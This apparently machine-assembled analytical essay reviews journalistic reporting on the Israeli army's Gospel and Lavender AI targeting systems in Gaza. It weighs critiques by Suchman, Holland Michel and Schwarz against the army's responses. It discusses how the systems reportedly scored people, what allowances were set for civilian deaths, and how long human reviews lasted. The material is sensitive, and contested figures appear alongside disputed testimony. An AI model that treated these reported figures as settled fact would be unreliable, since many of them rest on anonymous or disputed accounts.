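# Academic criticism of AI targeting in Gaza and of the companies that supply AI to militaries

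## What has been reported about AI targeting in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel responded by bombing and then invading the Gaza Strip, home to some 2.3 million Palestinians. Since November 2023, journalists have reported that the Israeli army (the Israel Defense Forces, or IDF) used artificial intelligence to propose targets in Gaza far faster than analysts could find them by hand. Two systems have drawn most of the attention. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) reportedly proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender reportedly scores people in Gaza by their suspected membership of armed groups.

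Legal commentators, including writers at West Point's Lieber Institute, class Lavender as an AI decision-support system, meaning software that sorts intelligence and recommends options, such as targets, to people who formally decide. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, but it concluded in 2024 that the Israeli tools do not belong in that class. Critics dispute how meaningful the formal human decisions are.

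Three of those critics matter most here. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of science and technology and professor emerita at Lancaster University, studies how people and machines work together and has written for years on military automation. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, writes on the ethics of military technology. Arthur Holland Michel, a journalist and researcher who co-founded the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College, writes on surveillance and military AI. Their arguments about Gaza rely heavily on journalists' findings. Suchman's January 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, for instance, responded to a single investigation of the Gospel.

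Two rules in the law of war recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former, so it applies to the use of software that labels people as militants. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. A standing allowance of civilian deaths per target raises questions under this rule. Commanders must judge proportionality on what they know before the attack, so a strike that kills civilians is not automatically unlawful. A strike on a real fighter can still be unlawful if it is disproportionate.

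### From surveillance data to a strike

Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote both of the main investigations for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, described the Gospel and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of generating targets with AI. All the sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken for both articles.

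The officers said the process begins with mass surveillance. Engineers gave Lavender data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it identified the traits they share. It then searched for those traits in the rest of the population and gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. No outsider has the list of traits. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for a very similar "target machine", such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and changing address often.

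Human Rights Watch inferred how Lavender probably works from a presentation that Unit 8200's head of AI gave in February 2023. The presentation described a tool that used positive-unlabelled learning, and Human Rights Watch believes this tool is either Lavender or something built on the same technology. Positive-unlabelled learning trains a program on some people labelled "militant" and many others with no label, so the training data need not include anyone whom an analyst has confirmed to be a civilian.

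Officers set the threshold score at which a person became a target, and they changed it. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when there were few targets, they attacked at a lower threshold. At times a looser definition of "Hamas operative" led the system to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said that the training data had included civil defence workers, which made the system more likely to pick out civilians with similar communication patterns.

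The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army let them adopt Lavender's output without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. When reviewing suspected junior fighters, they only had to check that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's name probably meant an error. An officer could check this by listening to the person's voice.

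The army then put Lavender's names into tracking software. It could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family home, and programs such as "Where's Daddy?" followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. Staff chose a munition, usually an unguided bomb if the target was junior, and compared the expected number of civilian deaths with the number the current rules allowed. Software estimated how many civilians were in the house, but according to Abraham the estimates were inaccurate. On several occasions the army bombed a house without the target inside, because nobody had checked in real time.

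The Gospel is a separate system that recommends structures to attack, and less about it is public. Its recommendations include the private homes of suspected militants, so they can overlap with the targets that Lavender and the tracking software produce together. The former officer who gave +972 Magazine the phrase "mass assassination factory" also said that a person looks at each target before an attack but need not spend much time on it.

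### The figures and who gave them

Later writers quote a handful of numbers from the two investigations, often without noting how differently they originated.

| Figure | Who gave it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days | The army's spokesperson | Its own figure |
| 100 new targets a day in May 2021, against 50 a year at times in the past | Aviv Kochavi, former chief of staff, in a press interview | A former commander's own figure |
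| Up to 37,000 people marked | Four anonymous intelligence officers | Denies that such a kill list exists |
| About 20 seconds of review per person | One anonymous senior officer, B. | Says an analyst must examine every target independently |
| About 90% accuracy | Anonymous officers, describing an internal check of several hundred names | Says no tool can be the sole basis for a target, however accurate |
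| Up to 15, or up to 20, civilian deaths per junior target | Anonymous officers who disagree on the number | Denies any automatic authorisation for a fixed number |

The most reliable figure is 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with roughly 136 a day in the 2021 operation. But it includes everything the army struck, and nobody has published how many of those targets the Gospel or Lavender proposed.

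B. described the figure of 37,000 as a peak, and said the total rose and fell with the threshold. It is the number of people marked, not the number bombed. The Lieber Institute commentary gives it as "at least 37,000", which presents the peak as a minimum. The 90% figure came from a sample that tested whether people had some affiliation with Hamas, and what such a rate would mean for the lawfulness of strikes is a separate question. B. recalled that the army permitted 15 civilian deaths per junior target in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. For senior commanders the officers spoke of more than 100, and one said that the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to hit the brigade commander Ayman Nofal on 17 October 2023.

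The officers also disagree about timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Yet the blanket approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks in, and a third source said the expansion to everyone on those lists came some weeks later, when ground troops entered. The witnesses may have served in different units and seen different things. Still, it would be rash to treat "the first weeks" as a period with one settled policy.

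Repetition in the press adds little confirmation. Fortune (2024) repeated the main figures but noted that it could not verify them. The NZ Herald published separate reporting that Lavender gives a percentage score for the likelihood that a Palestinian belongs to a militant group. It also reported that several officers had long worried that the machine-learning technology, which speeds up decisions, concealed underlying flaws. This reporting supports the account of what Lavender does, but the 20-second figure still depends on what B. said.

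### What NAZA adds

In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, an 80-minute documentary produced by The Guardian, at the Venice Film Festival. The title is the army's shorthand for collateral damage, the civilian harm that planners expect from a strike. The directors say in +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) that over three years they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, on condition of anonymity.

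The earlier articles had already covered the AI tools, the strikes on family homes and the allowances for civilian deaths. The directors also say that they published some of the film's testimony almost as soon as they recorded it, so the film's 24 witnesses cannot simply be added to the previous seven and six. The film adds a larger body of first-hand testimony and makes a stronger charge. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), a Reuters report, summarises the charge that planners routinely built mass civilian deaths into their decisions. One officer describes hundreds of cases in which he gave clearance to bomb knowing that a family was going about its evening, with a television on or a baby crying. The directors conclude that the killing was intentional and that the presence of a wanted man was incidental.

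That conclusion goes beyond the testimony about procedure. *Israel's AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary*, a Media Line article in The Jerusalem Post, objects that calculating expected civilian harm is no evidence of targeting civilians, since commanders must estimate that harm to limit it. It also points out that in 2024 B. himself described bombing as subject to an examination of collateral damage. The objection is sound, since an army could hardly apply proportionality without such an estimate, but it leaves open how high the limits were and whether anyone weighed them for each strike.

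### The army's account

The IDF (2024) published its fullest description of the two systems in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026. It says the Gospel combines large datasets and suggests physical objects that an analyst might research. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that being listed in it is not enough to make someone a target. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, in a separate process that includes operational, legal and humanitarian advice. The IDF says proportionality must be assessed individually each time, never by category, and that the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

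The IDF first responded to *NAZA* on 11 September 2026, saying that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served at all. It repeated that only people select and approve strikes. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that senior officers also complained that the film-makers had not shared the film with the army and so had denied it a fair chance to answer specific allegations.

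On 1 October the army gave a detailed answer, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It said its directives distinguish fighters from civilians and prohibit attacks on civilians, and that it has never planned a strike expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". It said AI has never independently selected a target and Lavender is not a list of approved targets. It denied that any directive had automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. It also said that an evacuation warning does not entitle anyone to disregard the civilians who stay behind, and that it assesses the results of its strikes, with reviews of hundreds of incidents. According to the army, the interviewees mostly knew only the early intelligence stages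 and were speculating about the rest.

The Guardian disputes that last point, i24NEWS reports in *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). The newspaper says that some interviewees took part in several stages, including final approval, and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources.

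Some of this conflict is less direct than it sounds, because the army mostly describes what its rules require, while the witnesses describe what they did. Both descriptions could be accurate. The Jerusalem Post has itself reported that the army sets formulas for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, though it says they were never meant to lead to automatic approval. The dispute over fixed numbers is then about how officers applied them. It is also unclear whether the denial about 500 deaths covers the roughly 300 deaths in the Nofal case.

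In April 2024 the IDF told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". A year earlier, in a private lecture at Tel Aviv University that Israeli media reported on, the Unit 8200 officer had described almost exactly such a system, which ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold for action. He too insisted that people make the final decisions. The IDF's statement is consistent with his lecture only if the tool he described had gone out of use or the army defines "predict" very narrowly.

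### What outsiders can establish

Besides official statements, press reports and interviews, Human Rights Watch used data it found in May 2024 in the source code of the army's evacuation website, where they had apparently been published by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, along with troop presence and a running count of attacks. They resemble press descriptions of a fourth tool, which tracks mobile phones to monitor evacuation and helps to project civilian harm. Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm the data's origin or use. If planners relied on them, some estimates of who was in danger were based on very old population figures.

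It could establish less about the better-known systems. It confirmed that the army uses a tool with the function of "Where's Daddy?", but could confirm no further technical detail. It could not document when or where the army used any of the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. It therefore finds that the attacks violated the laws of war if officers acted on the outputs without sufficient scrutiny and civilians died as a result. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the defence think tank RUSI, similarly holds that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems. The army could make the claims easier to judge without granting that access, but i24NEWS notes that it has yet to release the numbers of civilians and fighters killed in the disputed strikes, or to say how often officers overrode an AI recommendation.

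Abraham reports that the army developed Lavender, and neither Human Rights Watch nor the army names an outside supplier for Lavender or the Gospel. No public evidence identifies either system as a commercial foundation model, a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data that users can adapt to many tasks. The dates also make this unlikely for the original versions. The IDF says it first used the Gospel operationally in 2021, and according to the Unit 8200 lecture, the scoring tool was first used in May of that year, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A later version could contain a commercial component without outsiders knowing. The army's reported use of Microsoft and OpenAI products is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

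## Whether a precise strike has a valid target

The Israeli army says its AI tools make its analysis more precise. Suchman's main objection to such claims is that "precision" covers two different things. Weapon precision is how reliably a weapon hits the point its user aims at. Target validity is whether the law permits an attack on the person or object at that point. A guided bomb that flies through the intended window is precise even if the man inside is a teacher an analyst mistook for a militant.

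Suchman doesn't number her premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Weapon precision and target validity are different things.
2. When officials claim that AI makes war more precise, they are talking about weapon precision.
3. A strike can be lawful only if its target is valid.
4. A classifier, meaning software that sorts people or objects into categories, reproduces the categories in its training data.
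5. So better weapons or faster analysis cannot settle who is a lawful target.

Few people would dispute the first and third premises. The second is true of many official claims but not of the most serious ones, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth.

### From drone strikes to the war in Iran

Suchman's *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) applied the argument to American counterterrorism. She started from Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance. Missile planners aimed at installations they had already identified, so "accuracy" could mean landing close to them. Counterterrorism forces look for people without uniforms, and someone first has to decide who those people are.

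Her example of the confusion is a 2012 remark by John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser. He suggested that no earlier weapon had let the United States distinguish more effectively between an al-Qaeda terrorist and innocent civilians. Suchman contrasts this with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2015. The count lists 52 of them as high-profile targets, 724 as children or other civilians, and 2,565 as "other". That last group could include many fighters, so the figures don't prove that most of the dead were civilians. But Brennan's claim can't be checked, because the identities of three-quarters of the dead aren't publicly known.

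Suchman's *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025) extends the argument to Gaza. It calls the claim that data-driven warfare is more precise "tragically false" and relies on Abraham's two investigations for evidence. Suchman made the case again on 10 March 2026, days into the war in Iran, in a guest lecture to doctoral students, which the UT Austin School of Information's *Guest Lecturer Dr. Lucy Suchman Warns of Risks of AI* (2026) summarises. The lecture touched on the 28 February bombing of an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 175 people, most of them young girls. The building had housed an Iranian military facility more than a decade earlier.

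If the attackers relied on an old record of that facility, the bomb may have landed exactly where they aimed it. Minab would then be a clear case of a precise weapon hitting an invalid target. It would not yet be a case about AI, because when the university published its summary in April, investigators were still examining whether AI had helped select the school, and even whether American forces had struck it. An outdated entry on a paper list could have led to the same result.

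### Ground truth and guilt by association

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labelled examples that developers treat as correct answers. They train a program on some of these examples and usually test it on others, so a high score means its output matches the labels. If the labels are wrong, a program can score very well and still give false answers. Suchman takes this point from the researcher Florian Jaton, who observed that an algorithm relies on its ground truth whenever it processes new data.

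Suchman's standard example comes from Project Maven, a programme the US Department of Defense announced in 2017 to automate the analysis of drone video. Workers labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories, one of which was "ISIS pickup truck". Anyone can check whether an image contains a truck, but "ISIS" is a claim about who owns or drives it. In her lecture, she said that this designation "is not something that the object itself carries with it".

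A truck with an ISIS flag and a machine gun bolted to its bed does carry some evidence of its allegiance. In 2020 Suchman asked what the profile of an ISIS pickup truck was, and what the other categories were. The Pentagon had published almost nothing that would answer these questions. So the example shows that the most important decision, about who counts as the enemy, came before any software ran, and that Maven's test scores could not measure whether the labellers had decided well, though it doesn't show that their labels were wrong.

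Suchman uses "guilt by association" to mean treating people as threats because of their connections, without evidence that they have done or planned anything. As the officers described it, Lavender scores people partly by their connections. Abraham reports that it sometimes flagged militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people whose phone had once belonged to one. According to B., the senior officer, most of its mistakes arose when a wanted man had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Checking only that the target was male would miss most of these mistakes.

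Intelligence agencies used people's associations long before they used AI, because a man who speaks every day to the commander of a rocket squad is more likely than his neighbour to belong to the squad. The problem arises when an officer treats that likelihood as if it determined the man's legal status.

Suchman's other example is a still from aerial footage of Gaza City, which Israel's lawyers showed to the International Court of Justice on 12 January 2024 while defending Israel against South Africa's charge of genocide. A white line marked the supposed boundary of al-Quds Hospital, and labels marked a man with a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. Counsel told the court that the image showed a militant going into the hospital.

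Forensic Architecture's *An Assessment of Visual Material Presented by the Israeli Legal Team* (2024) disputes this. The London research group found that the hospital probably consists of three buildings, each with a red crescent on top, and that the army's line wrongly included two more buildings to the north. Of those two, the one visible in the still had a dessert shop on the ground floor and what looked like flats above it. A former director general of Gaza's hospitals confirmed that it was not part of the complex. The group also watched the full video, which the army had released two months earlier, and found that the man never enters the hospital.

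Forensic Architecture itself calls the man a fighter, so he may well have been a valid target. The wrong label changes the status of the place. The law of war gives hospitals special protection, which they can lose if a warring party uses them to harm its enemy, and Israel's lawyers offered the picture as evidence of such use. Neither the group nor Suchman says that AI drew the line. The case supports her view that a label can settle a legal question before anyone has argued it, but the people who attached this label may have made the mistake without any software.

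### What the 90% figure measures

A precise strike can still have an invalid target if the person was mislabelled. Abraham reports that army staff checked Lavender internally and found it 90% accurate in identifying an affiliation with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked at the peak, 33,300 were labelled correctly and 3,700 were not.

But Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a person could be affiliated with it without fighting. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of the 33,300 worked in civilian roles and took no part in hostilities. Removing those 11,100 people leaves 22,200 valid targets, or 60% of the list.

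| What counts as a correct label | Correct | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation with Hamas | 33,300 | 3,700 | 90% |
| A fighting role, on the invented assumption | 22,200 | 14,800 | 60% |

The two rows use the same list and software but different definitions of "member". If *c* is the share of correctly labelled people who hold civilian roles, the share of valid targets is 0.9 × (1 − *c*). If *c* is one half, 45% of the targets are valid. Nobody outside the army knows the real value of *c*.

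The gap between the 90% figure and the share of valid targets may be small. Abraham says that the check measured affiliation with Hamas, but he soon describes the other 10% as people who were not in its military wing at all. If the staff checked for membership of the military wing rather than just affiliation with Hamas, 90% is much closer to a measure of target validity. One of his sources doubted that the line was so clear. He asked whether someone counts as an operative if they help Hamas in various ways without drawing a salary, or if they used to belong and have left.

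A loose definition of "operative" also inflates the accuracy rate. If the checkers treat police officers as operatives, every police officer the system marks counts as a correct identification, and the rate rises as more of these civilians go on the list. Because army staff did the checking, the rate measures how often Lavender's classifications matched theirs, so it could not reveal mistakes common to both.

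Another reason to doubt that the 90% figure held at the peak is that officers kept moving the threshold. A lower threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, so mistakes are probably more common among them.

### Holland Michel's alternative

Holland Michel's *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, which the online forum Just Security published in May 2024, examines the same problem from the software user's side. He argues that a computer does what its code and data make it do, unless it malfunctions or someone hacks it. If soldiers kill a child because a program labelled a stick as a gun, the soldiers are at fault, since the law of war places duties only on people.

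Taken literally, this claim is overstated. Labelling a stick as a gun is an error whoever is to blame, and Holland Michel himself calls it a misidentification. His point is that a person must understand three things about the output on the screen to be responsible for a decision.

Uncertainties are whatever the data leave out. An infrared satellite feed contains no colour, and a training set may include no children holding sticks. Assumptions turn data into information. A system might be built on the assumption that anything approaching at more than 300 knots is a threat, although airliners often fly faster than that. Biases arise when the world a system operates in differs systematically from the one its makers built it for. A program that treats everyone carrying a gun as a threat will be biased against farmers who carry guns to protect their livestock.

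Holland Michel applies this to Gaza, where the army reportedly treats frequent changes of phone number as one sign of a militant. Civilians there also change numbers often, because they have lost their phones or their service in the war. They must often change address too, which is another sign in the Unit 8200 commander's book. Frequent changes of address might have helped to pick out militants in 2021, but by the spring of 2024 almost everyone in Gaza had been forced to move, so the sign, if Lavender still used it, described most of the population.

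He does not believe anyone can remove all bias from such a system. The best a military can do is learn what the biases are and use the system only where they are less likely to matter. Even a system that is right 99.9% of the time would not satisfy him unless the military could explain how it applies the law to the remaining cases, which would number 37 on a list of 37,000 people.

A military could try to meet this demand, though he calls the training involved a monumental challenge. Officers who are allowed to adopt a list without asking why a name is on it do not meet it. Suchman's objection is more basic. An officer might understand every assumption in Lavender and still be working with a definition of "Hamas operative" that includes people whom the law protects. She concluded in 2020 that there is "no technological solution to this problem", and she would rather see the money go to diplomacy.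 Holland Michel's advice is more useful to a military that has already decided to use AI, but it offers less protection when the policy the officer is carrying out is at fault.

### Would people do any better?

The best reply to Suchman comes from Robert Work, the former US deputy secretary of defense who set up Project Maven. In early 2021 he was vice chairman of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress. Suchman (2022), in *Imaginaries of omniscience*, transcribes what he told a public session. Work cited a study of almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan. He said that target misidentification caused half of the cases where forces hit a non-combatant or a restricted site, and that a human had made the mistake every time. His hypothesis, "to be proven", was that AI would improve identification and so reduce civilian deaths, and he considered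 it a moral imperative at least to pursue this.

Work is talking about target validity, or at least a large part of it. The Israeli army is too. Early in the war, it claimed that the Gospel helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The second premise therefore fails for these claims, and pointing out that an accurate weapon can hit the wrong person does not answer them.

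Suchman's answer has to rest on the fourth premise. She says that automated systems cannot rise above the human knowledge that goes into them, and that they reproduce and amplify its categories. This is persuasive for a category such as "militant", but less so for simpler questions. People can check afterwards whether an object was a stick or a gun, so developers can build reliable ground truth for that question, and software might well identify the object more accurately than a tired soldier looking at poor video. In a commentary critical of the Israeli systems, RUSI accepts that machine learning could in theory make analysts much more accurate by combining their intelligence, but adds that a model would probably also inherit its makers' biases.

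Several of Suchman's own cases are human failures. In 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in a NATO air strike on a crowd around two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz, Afghanistan. More than 100 people died, most of them arguably civilians. Suchman recounts that the pilots repeatedly questioned the order, but a controller on the ground assured them that everyone there was hostile. Klein had justified the air support by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, but there were no troops at the scene. She takes the case as proof that prejudice and pressure shape what soldiers see, and that data analysis would only reinforce both. Work could fairly reply that a computer can check the position of one's own troops.

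B. made a similar case for Lavender. He told Abraham that he had much more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He also said the machine "did it coldly", which made it easier. A system that removes the desire for revenge from these decisions may also remove hesitation.

None of this proves Work right. At another of the commission's sessions, he went well beyond his own hypothesis and guaranteed that AI tools would be right more often than people facing a flood of data. The commission (NSCAI) was more careful in print, writing that increasingly accurate target recognition has "the potential to reduce" misidentification. The study that Work cited gives how often people were at fault, which is not evidence of how software would have done in their place.

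Suchman had good grounds for writing in 2022 that evidence for the promise is lacking. Her stronger claim, in 2020, was that automated analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" operations that were already discriminatory and indiscriminate. To support that, she would need to show that AI identifies targets worse than people do, and she doesn't. Her argument explains why AI would not automatically improve targeting, and why a system trained on a bad definition would apply it. But people also apply bad definitions without machine learning. As she notes, the Obama administration reportedly counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence proved him innocent after his death.

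Testing whether the software reduces mistakes would require giving the same cases to analysts with and without it, then checking both groups' decisions against independent knowledge of who the people were, using the legal definition of a lawful target. The army's reported check of Lavender made no such comparison. A 10% error rate would halve the mistakes if analysts working by hand under the same pressure would have marked the wrong person 20% of the time, but multiply them by five if that figure were 2%.

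## Whether speed and volume cause the harm

Software can do more harm than human analysts even if it makes fewer mistakes per target. If analysts working by hand find 50 targets a year and get a fifth wrong, they make ten mistakes. A system with half that error rate makes 3,700 mistakes when it marks 37,000 people. Elke Schwarz mostly criticizes the Israeli systems for this increase in output and the pace that comes with it.

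She argues that speed leaves people too little time to judge. She also argues that volume becomes the measure of success, so staff look for more targets rather than better ones, and that systematic procedure weakens the moral restraint of those who follow it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an army could rush its reviews without rewarding volume, or kill slowly and methodically with no restraint.

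### Twenty seconds per person

In *Gaza war*, an April 2024 article for The Conversation, Schwarz argued that systems such as Lavender "accelerate the kill chain". The kill chain is the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. Because people think more slowly than computers, they have less and less room in a process designed for speed. They also tend to trust a computer that works too fast for them to follow. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.

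Her main comparison is with the US military's Project Maven. Bloomberg had reported that an operator using the latest version could sign off on 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, and an army officer described the work as "Accept. Accept, Accept". That cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. But two minutes is also short, so software can't be the only reason for the hurry.

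Other writers make the same point about decision-support systems in general. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Holland Michel says that these systems do not "make" decisions but "directly and often significantly influence" the people who do. Zhou and Greipl, in *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024), warn that the way the systems work makes it harder for people to exercise judgment. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), published by Opinio Juris, argues that some designs reduce the human role to "nominal input". These are good reasons not to treat human approval as proof of human judgment, but they don't show how often Israeli officers approved a wrong recommendation.

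The 20-second figure comes from the officer B. At that rate, reviewing all 37,000 people on the list at its peak would take roughly 206 hours. The table compares this with longer reviews by a hypothetical team of 100 officers.

| Review per person | Total time | Time for each of 100 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 62 hours |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 370 hours |

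Spending ten minutes on each person would have taken each officer about eight working days. A large army could manage that, so the length of the list alone did not force anyone to review a name in 20 seconds. If B. is right, his superiors decided that a longer check was not worth the delay.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official, told Holland Michel for Carnegie Council's *When the War Machine Decides* (2024) that policymakers could use the time AI saves to pause and review targets more carefully, but she doubted that they would. She also warned against assuming that a slow process is a safe one. American drone strikes went through several agencies, and a strike in Kabul in August 2021 still killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

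The 206-hour figure also depends on officers having reviewed all 37,000 people and on B.'s colleagues having worked at his pace, and nobody has shown either. It leaves out the other people who handled a case before a bomb fell. Elliott's *Expedient or Reckless?* summarises an account by two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, who say the tools serve only "a very preliminary" part of the process. Legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations in a "target room", and Mimran says they sometimes reject them.

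This answers Schwarz only if someone in the target room goes back to the intelligence and checks again whether the man is a militant. Otherwise, the first 20 seconds were the only check of whether he was one. The later steps that Abraham's officers described were mostly about where he was and how many civilians would die with him.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, doubts that the lawyers had enough time. The Israeli air force announced that it had struck 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its campaign and 3,600 in the first 100, an average of 36 an hour. Mimran thought that the command running the war had at most about 50 lawyers, and Elliott guesses that perhaps ten were working on targets at a time. On those numbers, each target could have had about 17 minutes of one lawyer's time. That is about 50 times as long as B.'s check, but it is little time to decide how many civilian deaths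 a target justifies.

A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments that not every file needs a lawyer. He had reviewed thousands of files himself, in a much less intense war, and called legal review of every file a best practice when feasible. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October who needed urgent protection, so the army could have gone more slowly. Careful legal review of every target seems unlikely given Elliott's arithmetic, though some of those targets were probably known Hamas sites that someone had examined before the war.

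Noah Sylvia of RUSI thinks that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue probably all contributed to the hurried reviews. Automation bias may be the least important of these. An officer with automation bias believes the machine and doesn't notice that he has stopped checking, but one of Abraham's sources did notice, saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Training might stop officers from trusting a computer too much, but it wouldn't help an officer whose commanders have told him that he doesn't need to check.

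### Targets as output

A "target factory", a term critics took from Israeli intelligence sources, is an organisation that produces targets in volume and is judged by how many it produces. As evidence, Schwarz cites an officer quoted by Abraham, who recalled constant pressure to "bring us more targets" and said, "They really shouted at us." In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) conclude that, with such systems in general, "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome."

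The best precedent Renic and Schwarz (2023) offer in *Crimes of Dispassion* is the Vietnam War. In their account, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara, a former Ford executive, tried to run the war by numbers, and the number that mattered was enemy dead. Soldiers who had to produce bodies defined "enemy" so broadly that almost anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes was a potential adversary. Wayne Smith, a medic, called the result "a real incentivizing of death".

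The officers' account of Gaza has the same structure. If commanders demand a number of targets and the supply runs short, the easiest way to find more is to lower the standard, as B. said officers did on slow days. No public document shows that the army rated units or promoted officers by the number of targets they produced, so the claim that they were "judged by how many" is based on accounts of shouting.

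If a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth is accurate, the demand for volume came from a politician, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, repeats the newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. When Halevi answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu told him he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

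Suchman went further in January 2024, arguing that the bombing of Gaza had shifted the case for AI targeting from precision and accuracy to "accelerating the rate of destruction". She said the army had admitted this, citing its spokesman at the time, Rear Admiral Daniel Hagari: "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy." Common Dreams had published the same English sentence in October 2023, crediting it to the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

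On 25 December, before Suchman's essay appeared, the IDF (2023) denied that Hagari ever said this in Hebrew or English. According to the army, he was briefing Israeli military correspondents on 10 October about its choice of targets and munitions, and said that in "balancing accuracy" and "the scope of damage", it was "focusing on maximum damage". The army says he meant damage to Hamas's military apparatus. It would translate the Hebrew word *diyuk* as "exactness", meaning selectiveness about which Hamas targets to hit. It quotes him only in fragments, joined by its own explanations, so its version doesn't settle exactly what he said either.

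Suchman should have mentioned the denial when she used the sentence. The army's correction still supports part of her argument, because it shows that volume was an aim. It describes a "strategic shift" from choosing particular Hamas targets to striking as many as possible. The evening before, in a briefing that the IDF (2023) published, Hagari had stressed how destructive the strikes were and said that their pace was five times that of an earlier campaign against Hezbollah.

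But the quoted remarks from Hagari don't mention AI, and the army still makes the argument from accuracy, which it repeated in the report the NZ Herald published. The aim of the bombing did change, as Suchman says, but she is wrong that the army's public case for AI changed with it.

### Procedure and moral restraint

*Crimes of Dispassion* is about autonomous weapons, and Renic and Schwarz extended its argument to the Gospel later the same month. They argue against people who think machines would fight more humanely because they feel no rage. Renic and Schwarz accept that enraged soldiers commit atrocities, but point out that calm, well-organised people have committed some of the worst ones, and they worry that AI makes calm, organised killing easier. They discuss colonial wars and Nazi Germany, but say explicitly that they are not drawing a moral equivalence.

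They explain how ordinary people come to take part using three processes from a 1973 work by the psychologist Herbert Kelman. In authorisation, a person acts on an authority's approval "without really making a decision". Routinisation breaks the task into small steps, so that the person attends to the details and rarely faces a moral question. Dehumanisation strips the victims of the status that would make killing them feel wrong. The accounts of the officers who spoke to Abraham fit this quite well. The army gave general permission to use Lavender's list, the officer's own task shrank to listening for a man's voice, and Lavender had already reduced the man to a score.

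Targeting can dehumanise people and erode restraint without AI. An American intelligence source said that people in the special operations community called a drone target a "selector" and stopped using his name. Barack Obama said of the drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms. Renic and Schwarz cite the programme as an example of eroding restraint, but if Obama's reforms worked, it also shows that a leader can restore some of it.

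Schwarz adds in her April 2024 article that urgency makes "collateral damage" and "military necessity", categories meant to restrain violence, enable more of it. A limit on civilian deaths could have this effect. If a rule allows up to 15 deaths for a junior militant, an officer who expects 12 may feel that he has nothing left to decide.

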